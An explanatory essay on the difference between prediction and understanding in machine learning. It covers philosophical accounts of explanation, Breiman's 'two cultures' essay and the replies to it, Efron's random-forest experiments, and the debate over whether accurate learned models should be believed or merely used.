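# Prediction versus Understanding in Machine Learning Research

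## What is the difference between predicting something and understanding it?

Predicting what a system will do means stating it correctly before looking. Understanding the system means knowing what a result depends on, well enough to say what would happen under different conditions. A person can be good at either one while being poor at the other.

Someone can use a barometer to forecast storms without understanding what causes them, because a storm usually follows when the needle drops sharply. But moving the needle by hand neither causes nor prevents a storm, because changes in air pressure drive both the needle and the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a clean version of this test, in which a randomizing device sets the dial regardless of the air pressure and the correlation between dial and storm disappears. Not knowing about air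 pressure doesn't make the forecasts any worse as long as nobody moves the needle.

Machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs derive their rules from examples, has made this old distinction a practical matter. Its models forecast the weather and predict the shapes of proteins very accurately, but often nobody can explain why a model produced a particular answer. Statisticians were already arguing about the trade-off between accuracy and insight in 2001, when Leo Breiman published an essay on it. Machine learning researchers still disagree about whether they collectively understand what they build.

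### How a network comes to predict

Most of these models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions built from many small units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the total, and passes the output to the next layer. A large network has billions of weights, and adjusting them changes what it computes.

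Training is the search for good weights. Suppose a network takes in pressure, humidity and wind speed, and puts out a probability that a storm will arrive within a day. It starts with random weights, and its first outputs are worthless. For each past day in the records, the training program compares the output with what the weather did and computes the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what happened. If a storm came and the network had put its chance at 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if the network had put it at 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss L for every weight w, and the program moves each weight a small step downhill:

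w → w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the step size. After enough repetitions the loss is low. The procedure does not distinguish causes of the outcome from signs of it, so if a barometer reading helps lower the loss, the model will learn to use it.

A low loss on the training days may only mean that the network has memorized them. Researchers therefore hold back some examples, the test data, and score the finished network on those. If it gets 95% of 10,000 test cases right, they can use elementary statistics to estimate that its accuracy on further cases is within about half a percentage point of that figure. They can do this without knowing how the network works, which is a large part of the method's appeal, but they must assume that the training cases, the test cases and the later cases are all independent draws from the same source.

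The conditions in which someone uses a model often differ from those in which the evidence was gathered, a difference called distribution shift. If the storm network, trained on raw pressure readings at the coast, were installed in a town 1,500 metres up, it might well predict a storm every morning, because the pressure there on a fine day is lower than at the centre of any typhoon on record. Its test score measured its performance only at the coast. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) see this as a general weakness of current models in science, whose performance improves with more data and computing power but stays brittle under distribution shift, often because the models rely on spurious correlations.

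### Three things one might understand

In machine learning, the question "Do we understand it?" is ambiguous because "it" may refer to the world, a trained network or the training process.

Researchers can try to predict or understand the world, a trained network, or the training process. A network can help someone predict tomorrow's rain, but understanding the rain means knowing what it depends on, such as moisture, temperature, and the movement of air. Someone may predict that the network will raise false alarms in the mountains without necessarily understanding which of its inputs and internal parts produce them. An engineer may be able to predict how far the loss will fall if the network gets ten times as much training data, without knowing why it falls by that much rather than half as much.

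Success with one of these objects does not carry over to the others. Someone who examined the inside of the storm network and found that its alarms depend on the barometer reading would understand the network better, but would know no more about what causes storms. Posner and colleagues argue that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, interprets the model and not the world. Conversely, a meteorologist who understands storms thoroughly may have no idea what a storm-forecasting network will do with an unusual reading.

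### The claim that prediction and explanation have the same form

For a while many philosophers of science held that explaining an event and predicting it were the same reasoning done at different times. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) is the classic statement of this view. Its first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury dips briefly and then climbs. It dips because the heat reaches the glass tube first, and the glass expands, giving the mercury more room. It climbs once the mercury warms too, because mercury expands much more than glass does. This explanation combines particular conditions (a glass tube, partly full of mercury, in hot water) with general laws about heat and expansion. Together they logically imply that the column will drop and then rise.

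Hempel and Oppenheim took this as the pattern for explanation in general. In their account, an explanation is a valid deduction of the sentence describing the event from the laws and conditions. The deduction must need the laws, and the premises must be true and testable by observation or experiment. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, from "nomos", the Greek word for law.

Prediction fits the same pattern. Someone who supplies the conditions and laws after E has happened is explaining E, while someone who starts with them and derives E before it happens is predicting it. Hempel and Oppenheim wrote that this difference is merely "pragmatic". They therefore held that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction. "The car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed" fails this test, since nobody could have derived the accident from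 the blowout alone.

Salmon's *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a history of the debate, separates their claim into two halves. One is that every explanation could have been a prediction. The philosopher Michael Scriven objected with the example of paresis, a late form of syphilis that strikes only people whose earlier syphilis went untreated. Untreated syphilis explains a patient's paresis, but only about a quarter of untreated patients develop it, so the right prediction for any one of them is that they will not. Salmon considers this a strong objection to the claim when explanations rest on statistical laws. It does not affect the claim for strictly deductive explanations, where it means little more than that the conclusion follows from the premises.

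The other half of the claim, that every prediction from laws is also an explanation, fared worse. Suppose a flagpole of height h stands on level ground with the sun at an angle θ above the horizon. Since light travels in straight lines, the shadow has length s = h / tan θ, and the pole's height and the sun's angle explain that length. The same equation can be rearranged as h = s · tan θ, so anyone who measures the shadow and the sun's angle can deduce the pole's exact height just as validly. Yet hardly anyone would say that the pole is ten metres tall *because* of its shadow. Similarly, even if it were a strict law that a storm follows every sharp drop in a barometer's reading, the drop would let us deduce the storm but would not explain it. By 1965 Hempel himself was treating this half of the claim as an open question.

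A deduction can also fail to explain its conclusion because it includes an irrelevant fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* repeats Salmon's example of John Jones, a man who takes birth control pills regularly. Since no man who does so gets pregnant, we can deduce that Jones won't either. This prediction is certain to be correct, but the pills are not the reason he won't get pregnant.

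The usual diagnosis is that an explanation must cite causes, which a derivation from laws may fail to do. Defenders of the deductive model fairly replied that "cause" is an obscure word, and that appealing to it settles little until somebody says what it means. That dispute is still open. The philosopher James Woodward has argued that certain patterns of statistical independence give causes and explanations their direction, and *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes* (Elliott and Lange, 2021) responds to him. But few philosophers reject the verdict that the length of a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain the flagpole's height, and one can accept it without a finished theory of causation.

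Salmon's closest example to machine learning is a prediction about figs. He has tried many from a particular tree and found them all tasteless, so he warns a friend who is about to bite into another. The warning is reasonable, but he doubts that it involves any law of nature. He inferred what the next fig would be like directly from the earlier ones. A neural network does something similar on an enormous scale. Hempel and Oppenheim's predictor needed true laws, but a trained network can give accurate answers without anyone having stated a law.

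### Two accounts of understanding

Woodward proposes that an explanation must answer what he calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (Hitchcock and Woodward, 2003) gives the example of a plant whose height Y depends on the water X₁ and fertilizer X₂ it receives: Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U, where U stands for unknown sources of error. The equation is not a law of nature, but it still explains something if it correctly gives the change in height that would follow if a gardener changed the water or fertilizer. The change must be an intervention, meaning that it affects height only through the water or fertilizer. Watering with a high-pressure hose that batters the plant does not count. A barometer predicts the weather but does not explain it, because no intervention on the needle alters the weather. On this account, understanding comes in degrees, and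 an explanation is deeper when its relationship holds under a wider range of interventions. The plant equation has a limited range, since drenching the plant on the last day of the season will not make it much taller. Similarly, *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023) describes a spring that pulls back in proportion to how far someone stretches it, until they stretch it too far and it breaks. A theory of how plants grow would go deeper than the equation, because it should still hold where the equation fails.

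The Dutch philosopher Henk de Regt defines understanding in terms of theories that scientists find intelligible. On his best-known criterion, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. For example, someone who pictures a gas as molecules bouncing off the walls of a sealed tank can see that heating the tank raises the pressure, because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often. Understanding a phenomenon then means having an explanation that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and does not contradict itself. Since intelligibility depends on scientists' skills, de Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, conclude that it varies with context and can change over time. A review of de Regt's book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*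 in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the worry that a story made up to fit the facts could meet all these conditions. It also reports that de Regt accepts that a shadow can explain a flagpole's height in some contexts, which many readers will count against him.

A person can have complete information about a system and still understand very little of it. A trained network is an example, and the two accounts lead to different conclusions about it. Its owner has every weight on disk and can run the network on any altered input to see what it would do, and so can answer all of Woodward's questions about inputs and outputs, one at a time. But running the network is observation, so an owner who can do nothing else has not predicted anything. The network is also not intelligible to that owner by de Regt's criterion, because the full calculation is the only way to reach its consequences.

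### Knowing that, knowing how and knowing why

Ordinary language makes a related distinction between knowing *that* something is so, knowing *how* to do something, and knowing *why* something happens. Long before Newton, as Salmon recounts, mariners knew that the tides follow the position and phase of the moon. A pilot could know how to bring a ship over a sandbar at high water and still struggle to explain the skill. Neither knew why the water rose. Newton's theory of gravitation explained why, and it can also be used to work out things that no tide table contains, such as that the moon would raise tides about one eighth as strong if it were twice as far away.

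Understanding also involves knowing how in de Regt's account, because using a theory well takes skill and judgment. A physicist who could recite the equations of gravitation but not apply them would hardly understand the tides. But people can know how to do something without understanding it, as ship pilots did when they worked with the tides for centuries before Newton. Similarly, an engineer can know that a network gets 95% of its test cases right, and know how to train another one as good by following a list of steps that have worked before. Someone can have a great deal of this recipe knowledge without knowing why any of the steps work.

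## What are Breiman's two cultures of statistical modeling?

Breiman's two cultures are two ways of drawing conclusions from data. In one, analysts assume that a particular random process, called a data model, generated the data. They estimate the unknown numbers in it and draw conclusions from the result. In the other, analysts use an algorithmic model, which can be any procedure that turns inputs into accurate predictions, without claiming that nature works the same way. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) complained that statisticians had committed themselves almost entirely to data models, and that this had led them to irrelevant theory and doubtful conclusions.

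Breiman had come to this view during thirteen years as a consultant, after resigning from a seven-year career as an academic probabilist. One project tried to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead from more than 450 weather variables. It used large linear regressions and failed because the final formula raised too many false alarms. Another project had to detect chlorine in a chemical compound from its mass spectrum, a record of the weights of the fragments the compound breaks into. Standard methods worked poorly on spectra of different lengths, but a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, got 95% right. When Breiman described the tree to a friend in the Berkeley statistics department, the friend first asked what the model for the data was.

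### Nature as a black box

Breiman pictured nature as a black box that takes in inputs x, such as a patient's test results, and produces a response y, such as whether the patient survives. An analyst may want to predict y for future values of x, or to learn how nature connects the two, a goal Breiman called "information".

A data modeler fills the box with an assumed formula. In linear regression it is

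y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_M x_M + ε

where ε is random noise that follows a bell curve. The modeler estimates the coefficients from the data and then reads each one as a measure of how its variable affects the response. An algorithmic modeler leaves the inside of nature's box unknown and looks for a function f(x) whose outputs come close to y on cases held back from the fitting. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and 2% in the second, along with many people in other fields. These figures were his guesses.

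Breiman's main objection was that conclusions from a data model are about the model, and hold for nature only if the model imitates nature well. Few analysts had checked whether theirs did. He recalled a study of faculty salaries that used linear regression to look for sex discrimination. The coefficient for gender was statistically significant, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination, although nobody had shown that a linear formula could have produced the salaries.

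By 2001 careful analysts ran goodness-of-fit tests, which check whether the data could plausibly have come from the assumed model, but Breiman thought these tests far too weak. He simulated data with seven inputs and a controlled amount of curvature, and the standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme. Theoretical work by Bickel, Ritov and Stoker also found that a test has little power unless its user specifies in advance what kind of misfit to look for. Plots of the residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted values, were no better. William Cleveland, a founder of the method, admitted at a Berkeley seminar that it could not uncover a bad fit in more than four or five dimensions. With many variables, then, many conflicting models will pass these checks, and they can be ranked by their accuracy on unseen cases but not by a yes-or-no test.

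### Rashomon, Occam and Bellman

Breiman drew three lessons from the machine learning research of the previous fifteen years, and gave each a name.

The Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models that predict about equally well. It is named after a Japanese film whose witnesses agree on the facts of a crime but give very different accounts of what happened. Suppose an analyst wants the best linear regression that uses five variables out of 30. There are about 140,000 candidates, and usually many of them have an error within 1% of the lowest. Two of these may have no variables in common, so the analyst would draw completely different conclusions from them about which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, starting from different random weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. This is a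 problem for anyone who wants to interpret the best model, but much less of one for a forecaster, who can average many competing models and often gain accuracy.

The second lesson is named after Occam's razor, the principle that simpler is better. In prediction, Breiman held, simplicity and accuracy conflict. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. When he showed a tree to a group of Colorado judges to explain delays in criminal trials, one remarked on the way out that he had always known District N was dragging its feet. A random forest predicts better by combining many trees, perhaps 100, and taking the most common answer. Each tree is trained on a random resample of the training cases, with each split chosen from a few random variables, so that the trees make different mistakes. On a set of letter images, the forest cut the error of a single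 tree from 12.4% to 3.4%. Breiman gave forests an F for interpretability, however, because nobody can follow 100 trees at once.

The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase "the curse of dimensionality" for the trouble that large numbers of variables cause. Statisticians had responded by deleting variables before they fitted anything. Breiman replied that every deletion throws away a little information, and that the newer methods gained by adding variables. A support vector machine, for example, separates two classes of cases with a flat boundary that leaves the widest possible gap. If no flat boundary exists, the analyst can add products of the original inputs as extra variables until one does. With 30 inputs and products of up to four at a time, that makes about 40,000 variables. This sounds like a recipe for memorizing the training data, but the statistician Vladimir Vapnik had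 proved that, when such a boundary exists, the expected error on new cases is at most

(expected number of support vectors) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of training cases and the support vectors are the cases on the edge of the gap. With 10,001 cases and 300 expected support vectors, the limit is 3%, however many variables there are.

### The hepatitis patients

Breiman denied that the Occam lesson forces a choice between accuracy and insight. He argued that an analyst should want accurate information about how inputs and responses are related, and that a model need not be simple to provide it. He advised analysts to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why."

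Breiman's main example used records on 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 variables for each. Since 32 of the patients died, always guessing survival would be wrong 20.6% of the time. He compared logistic regression, a standard data model that converts a weighted sum of the variables into a probability, with a random forest.

| Method | Error on held-out patients |
|---|---|
| Always guess survival | 20.6% |
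| Logistic regression, all 19 variables | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression, variables 7 and 11 only | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression, variable 12 only | 15.7% |
| Random forest, all 19 variables | 12.3% |
| Random forest, variable 12 only or 17 only | 14.3% |

Users of logistic regression usually judge a variable's importance by dividing its coefficient by its standard error. Variables 7 and 11 ranked highest by this measure, yet a regression on those two alone did worse than predicting that every patient would survive. For the forest, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time among the patients each tree had not been trained on, and measured how much the error rose. Variables 12 and 17 ranked highest by this method. Either of them alone gave an error of 14.3%, and using both was no better because they are highly correlated.

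Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron had earlier resampled the same data 500 times and repeated the selection of important variables each time. None of the four variables in the original analysis was selected in more than 60% of the samples, so they warned against taking the selection too seriously. Breiman explained that when a sample's model included variable 12, it did not need variable 17, and vice versa.

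The example shows that a data model with poor accuracy can give a misleading list of important variables, and that its user may never notice without testing it on held-out cases. It is weaker evidence against data models in general. The gap between 17.4% and 12.3% amounts to about eight patients. Logistic regression on variable 12 alone beat logistic regression on all 19, so part of the problem was fitting too many coefficients to too few patients. Breiman also refers to the variables only by number and doesn't say what they measure. He had learned which inputs the forest's accuracy depended on, but that is not enough to explain why the patients died.

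### Replies from Cox, Efron and Hoadley

The journal printed several replies along with Breiman's essay. The most critical came from David Cox of Oxford. Breiman had mentioned Cox's model for survival times as an unthinking default in medical journals. Cox accepted, somewhat reluctantly, that a black box may be the best choice when the new cases closely resemble the old ones, as in short-term economic forecasting or flood warnings. But people often want predictions for conditions very different from those in the data, such as how the British epidemic of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, would develop, or how many fewer Americans would get cancer each year if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. No held-out test set contains the answer to the X-ray question, because all the data were collected without that reduction. Cox thought that such predictions become more and more tentative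 without some understanding of the underlying process.

Breiman quoted this passage in his rejoinder and wrote "I agree," adding that for such questions he too would build a model from the available data, common sense and knowledge of the subject. He objected to what he saw as Cox's wish to use data models for everything, including problems in genetics and astronomy where Breiman thought it hopeless to begin with a formal model. When Cox called his picture of mainstream statistics a caricature, Breiman answered that most people who analyze data run standard software packages, and that they outnumber careful analysts like Cox by at least 100 to 1. Breiman's agreement with the passage matters more than the dispute over who counts as mainstream, because it means that accuracy on held-out cases is the deciding test of a model only where later cases will resemble the earlier ones.

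Efron, of Stanford, wrote that the essay looked like an argument for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle", even on a second look. He warned that new methods always look better than old ones, partly because researchers put more effort into tuning them. He also thought that prediction is only occasionally enough. The post office will be happy with any program that reads addresses correctly, but the doctor who first studied the hepatitis patients also wanted to understand the disease. Efron questioned what it meant to call a variable "important", since variable 12 or 17 had appeared in 60% of the redrawn samples, but variable 19 had appeared in 59%.

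Breiman replied that science moves from simple models to complex ones. He compared this to physics, where researchers accept that general relativity is harder than Newton's theory and get what information they can from it. But random forests are harder to interpret than relativity, because physicists can often see roughly what its equations imply without a full calculation, and nobody can do that with 100 trees. Breiman conceded more about variable importance, admitting that the idea had no satisfactory theoretical definition.

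Bruce Hoadley, who worked at the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, agreed with most of the essay but not with the Occam lesson. On one data set, he had built a scorecard, which adds up points for each item in a customer's record, that slightly outperformed a colleague's 2,000-weight neural network. He also doubted that anyone can measure a variable's importance, because in his experience, if a variable is important in one accurate black box, someone can build another that is just as accurate without it.

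### How a false model can predict better than the true one

Breiman concluded from his examples that higher accuracy goes with more reliable information about the mechanism behind the data. Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) shows that this can fail even when one of the competing models is exactly right.

She distinguishes explanatory modeling, which uses data to test a causal theory, from predictive modeling, which uses them to predict new cases. The average squared error of a prediction has three parts:

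expected error = noise + bias² + variance

The noise is variation in the response that no model could remove. Bias is error from using the wrong formula, and variance is error from estimating the formula's coefficients from a limited sample. Someone testing a theory wants as little bias as possible, while a forecaster wants the smallest total error and will accept some bias if that reduces variance by more.

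Suppose the truth is y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε, where x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and each has a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The noise has variance σ², and there are n cases to learn from. Leaving out x₂ adds β₂² to the error on average, because its effect is now missing. It also removes about σ²/n, the variance that came from estimating β₂. So the false, smaller model predicts better whenever

β₂² < σ²/n

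Let β₂ be 0.1, the noise variance 4 and the sample size 100. Leaving out x₂ adds 0.01 to the expected error and removes 4/100, or 0.04. The expected error is about 4.05 for the false model and 4.08 for the true one. The false model does better because the estimate of β₂ has a standard error of 0.2, twice β₂ itself, so assuming that the effect is zero usually gives a smaller error than estimating it. Above 400 cases, the true model has the lower expected error.

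The false model's predictive advantage here is tiny, but it wrongly implies that changing x₂ would do nothing, and that error may matter a great deal. According to Shmueli, a false model is more likely to predict better than the true one when data are noisy, samples are small, the omitted effects are weak or the predictors are highly correlated. These conditions are common in medicine and the social sciences.

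She advises treating explanatory power and predictive accuracy as two separate dimensions and reporting both. She also thinks theorists need prediction, because if an opaque algorithm predicts something much better than the best available theory, the theory is probably missing something. Many fields never make this comparison. She and a colleague searched 1,072 articles in the two leading information systems journals and found 52 that made predictive claims. Only seven of those had built or tested predictive models properly.

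### Efron's prostate cancer study

Nearly two decades after his reply to Breiman, Efron (2020) tried out the algorithms himself in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*. The three tasks in the title are predicting new cases, estimating the underlying quantity or curve, and deciding which individual variables matter (attribution).

He suspects that prediction is the easiest of the three. In his example, a statistician estimates the center of a bell curve from 25 measurements, using either their mean or their median. The median's average squared error is 57% larger than the mean's. But when the same two numbers are used to predict a 26th measurement, the median's error is only 2% larger, because most of the error comes from the new measurement's own variation, which neither method can reduce. Crude methods can therefore be good enough for prediction when they would be unacceptable for estimation.

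Efron's main example is a study of 102 men, 52 with prostate cancer and 50 without, that recorded the activity of 6,033 genes in each man. He randomly split the men in half, grew a random forest on one half and tested it on the other. The forest misclassified one of the 51 men in the test half, an error rate of 2%. After repeating this with 100 more random splits, he estimated the error rate at about 3.7%.

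The forest also ranked the genes by importance, and 348 of them had a score above zero. Efron deleted the top gene and grew a new forest, which made no errors. He then deleted the top 5, the top 10 and so on, up to all 348, and no forest made more than three errors. The forest grown without those 348 genes relied on 364 others. When he deleted these as well, the next forest made one error. Hundreds of genes could stand in for one another, compared with two variables in the hepatitis data. The ranking described one particular forest and didn't show which genes the accuracy depended on, let alone which are involved in the disease.

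Efron then changed the split, training the forest on the men with the lowest identification numbers and testing it on those with the highest, while keeping the same balance of patients and healthy men. The error rose to 24%. The error of boosting, another method that combines many small trees, rose from 4% to 28%. He conjectures that the researchers numbered the men in the order they joined the study, and that laboratory procedure changed slightly over time. A random split hides the effect of any such changes because it mixes early and late cases in both halves. Efron writes that he would hesitate to recommend the forest to a friend worried about prostate cancer.

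This is one small data set, and nobody has confirmed the explanation. But Efron also simulated a study in which he knew the cause, because he had given each gene short spells of activity over 400 days. The forest's error was 19% when the test cases were chosen at random and about 45%, close to chance, when they came from the last 80 days. He also conjectures that models built from many weak signals are more prone to such failures than models built from a few strong ones.

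Older statistical methods had the opposite strengths. The lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, made 13 errors on the prostate test set, while the forest made one. But it gave a useful list of 29 genes that differed strongly between the patients and the others when it was applied to all 102 men.

### Twenty years later

By 2020 Efron considered Breiman the more prescient of the two. Much of Breiman's practical advice was no longer in dispute by 2021, when *Observational Studies* marked the essay's anniversary with a collection of comments. *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021) predicts that new readers will find many of his recommendations uncontroversial. It attributes the progress since 2001 to statisticians who analyzed algorithms such as random forests with their traditional tools, rather than to a change of culture. He and Wang (2021), in *Comments on "Two Cultures"*,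 were also optimistic about the profession. But *Breiman's "Two Cultures" Revisited and Reconciled* (2020) describes a division that had kept growing, especially since the rise of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers).

Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, still sided largely with Cox and Efron. He thought Breiman had set an impossible standard by treating every data model as a claim about how the data arose, when most statisticians use models as approximations. For example, in the 1960s Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used word counts to identify who wrote 12 disputed *Federalist* papers, the essays that argued for ratifying the US Constitution. Their model treated James Madison's words as draws from a probability distribution, which is not how he chose them, but it gave strong or decisive evidence that he wrote all 12. Kass also objected to testing on held-out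 data as the main standard in science. Such testing assumes that the test data are statistically equivalent to the new data that scientists care about, which he considered reasonable in much of business and "staggeringly strange" in most scientific work.

Bradic and Zhu (2021), in *Comments on Leo Breiman's paper "Statistical Modeling"*, wrote that Breiman was right but that accurate prediction is no longer enough. They simulated studies of a treatment whose true effect they knew, and used random forests to adjust for differences between treated and untreated people. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true effect in 95% of such studies. With 200 variables, the intervals contained it in 18.5% of studies of 1,000 people and 0.1% of studies of 6,000, because the estimates in the larger studies clustered more tightly around the wrong value. The method nearly reached 95% in a simulation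 with only two variables and 6,000 people. Bradic and Zhu could not explain why it failed in the other simulations, but their result counts against any general claim that good predictors also give good information about causes.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, known for his work on causal reasoning, wrote that Breiman's idea of separating data-fitting from interpretation had held up over time, but he amended it substantially (Pearl, 2020). In his view, an opaque algorithm can do the fitting as long as a causal model guides it and does the interpreting. That causal model has to come from somewhere other than the algorithm's accuracy. In *Reasoning Using Data*, Baiocchi and Rodu (2021) would replace the two cultures with three kinds of reasoning. One relies on study design, as in a randomized trial, and another relies on a model. They think Breiman was really describing the third, which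 they call outcome reasoning.

The Rashomon effect has held up better than the Occam lesson. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, points out that the effect makes it hard to draw conclusions or automate decisions from any one fitted model, and machine learning researchers have since found equally accurate networks that behave differently in use. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) uses the Rashomon effect to argue against the Occam lesson. If a great many models predict about equally well, some of them may well be simple, and an analyst who looks for a simple one need not settle for a black box. Hoadley's scorecard was an early example of such a simple model.

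Statisticians have not settled on a successor to Breiman's scheme. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) criticizes him for treating prediction as the end goal and for trusting tests on shuffled data, the practice that hid the drift in Efron's example. It proposes a third culture concerned with intervention. Large language models have also made the argument harder to avoid, because they handle language fluently with little use of what linguists know about grammar. *"Rebuilding" Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026), which records a discussion among statisticians, includes a call for the profession to reconsider what it means by "understanding" and "knowledge".

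## Should an accurate learned model be believed or only used?

Someone can rely on an accurate model without believing that it describes anything. Navigators find a ship's position by treating the stars as lights on a sphere that turns around the Earth. No such sphere exists, but the calculated positions are correct. Instrumentalists hold that a successful model is a tool of this kind, and that nobody needs to believe its description. Realists hold that a model's success is a reason to believe that it describes reality at least roughly.

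Philosophers developed both views for written theories. A trained network contains no sentences to believe, so a realist about networks has to claim instead that the quantities a network computes correspond to things in the world, or that the relationships it relies on also hold in the world.

### The case for only using it

Bas van Fraassen gave this side its most influential modern argument in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He called a theory empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true. Two theories can agree about everything observable and still disagree about what is unobservable. No observation could favour one over the other, so anyone who believes one takes on a risk of error that no evidence could reduce. Van Fraassen concluded that scientists can accept a theory and work with it wholeheartedly while believing only that it is empirically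 adequate. For example, an engineer can use the theory of electrons to design circuits without deciding whether electrons exist.

An empirically adequate model must be right about every observable event, including those nobody has recorded, which requires much more than a high test score. The storm network from the coast is not empirically adequate, since it predicts storms on fine days in the mountains. Even people who only want to use a network must therefore decide how far to trust it, and they cannot decide this from its test score alone.

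Machine learning seems to let instrumentalists go further and do without theories altogether. Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, call the outputs of learning algorithms "naked predictions", meaning numbers that come with no account of what exists. They set out a case for being satisfied with these, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Prediction is valuable, both in itself and because it helps people control things.
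2. Any further aim of science must "pay its way" by adding something of value that prediction does not.
3. Given enough data, a learning algorithm predicts as accurately as any theory could, and it also works on systems too complicated for anyone to have a good theory of.
4. Science therefore does not need theories.

One reply is that theories can apply in new settings. Newton's law of gravitation works unchanged in another solar system, so an astronomer can start using it there immediately. Hooker and Hooker answer, on the instrumentalist's behalf, that the astronomer uses only relationships between inputs and outputs, which an algorithm could supply just as well. But this assumes either that somebody has already collected data from the other solar system or that the relationships also hold there, and the astronomer's reason for expecting them to hold came from the theory.

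Hooker and Hooker themselves have doubts about systems whose dynamics change form. If you press gently on the ends of a perfectly straight ruler, it stays straight, but at a certain load P it suddenly bows to one side. Engineers can calculate that load for a ruler that nobody has ever bent:

P = π²EI / L²

Here L is the length, E is the stiffness of the material, and I depends on the shape of the cross-section. If a network were trained only on smaller loads, every ruler in its data would be straight, and nothing in the data would show that rulers bend under larger loads. Hooker and Hooker base their own doubt on rounding errors, which can matter a great deal when tiny differences have large effects. They do not consider this argument final, and it seems weaker than the problem of missing data, because a computer that solves a theory's equations also has to round.

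Hooker and Hooker ultimately reject the conclusion for another reason. They think people also want to know what exists and how it works, and that this knowledge is worth having even if it never improves a prediction. An accurate network might not provide it. They imagine a Newton who never found the law of gravitation but could apply machine learning to astronomical data. By comparing the network's internal states for different planets and moons, he would probably get hundreds of pages of numerical relationships rather than the inverse-square law. A Martian might be quite comfortable with those pages, so Hooker and Hooker ask whether an "interpretable" model is anything more than one humans find convenient.

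Instrumentalists can also cite the Rashomon effect to argue that accuracy does not distinguish a true model from its rivals. McCormick (2026) argues in *Position* that machine learning does best in settings with many variables that are only proxies for what matters, and that in these settings many incompatible mechanisms produce essentially the same relationships within the range of the data. If so, neither accurate predictions nor a coherent story is enough to show that anyone has found the mechanism.

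Suppose researchers measure a protein level X and the severity of a disease Y, each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The two follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.6. The protein may cause the disease, the disease may raise the protein, or an infection may cause both. In every case, the best prediction of Y for a patient with a protein level of 2 is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and data on more patients would not change that. But if a drug raised everyone's protein level to 2, average severity would rise to 1.2 if the protein causes the disease and stay at 0 otherwise. A trial of the drug could therefore show whether the protein causes the disease, which held-out accuracy cannot. This is a strong argument against believing a model because of its test score alone, but not against believing one whose predictions about interventions have also been confirmed by experiment.

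### The no-miracles argument

Realists start from the success itself. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the argument in steps:

1. Scientific theories make accurate predictions about things that nobody had yet observed.
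2. If the theories were very far from the truth, this would be a miraculous coincidence.
3. A straightforward explanation of their success is better than a miraculous one.
4. So our best theories are approximately true, and the things they mention are real.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then substitute neural networks for theories. Like a theory, a network condenses data into something that predicts new cases, and some networks do this remarkably well. AlphaFold 2, developed by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. According to King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a database now offers predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Such a network's accuracy would be very surprising if nothing inside it corresponded even roughly to anything in nature. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude there is good reason to think successful networks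 represent real things.

Van Fraassen replied to the original argument that the success of current theories is no miracle, because scientists discard the theories that fail. This explanation fits networks even better, since training searches for weights that reduce error. Success on held-out cases is harder to explain this way, but a network can achieve it by using any regularity that those cases share with the training data. Efron's random forest for prostate cancer may have done this, since it did much worse when he stopped choosing the test cases at random.

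*Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) argues that a no-miracles argument for learned models should rest on success under distribution shift. Success on unseen inputs is not enough, because it is hard to separate what an opaque model has captured about its target from whatever else it has captured.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the models that training might produce gets the mechanism right, and that such a model passes a given test 95% of the time. If a wrong model passes 5% of the time, the probability that a model which passed is right is

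(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

The wrong models are so numerous that they account for 98% of the passes. But if a test under new conditions passes only one in 10,000 wrong models, the probability that a passing model is right rises to about 0.90. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that an earlier formal version of the no-miracles argument neglected such base rates, and point to a later version that accounts for them. Nobody knows the right numbers for real networks, though.

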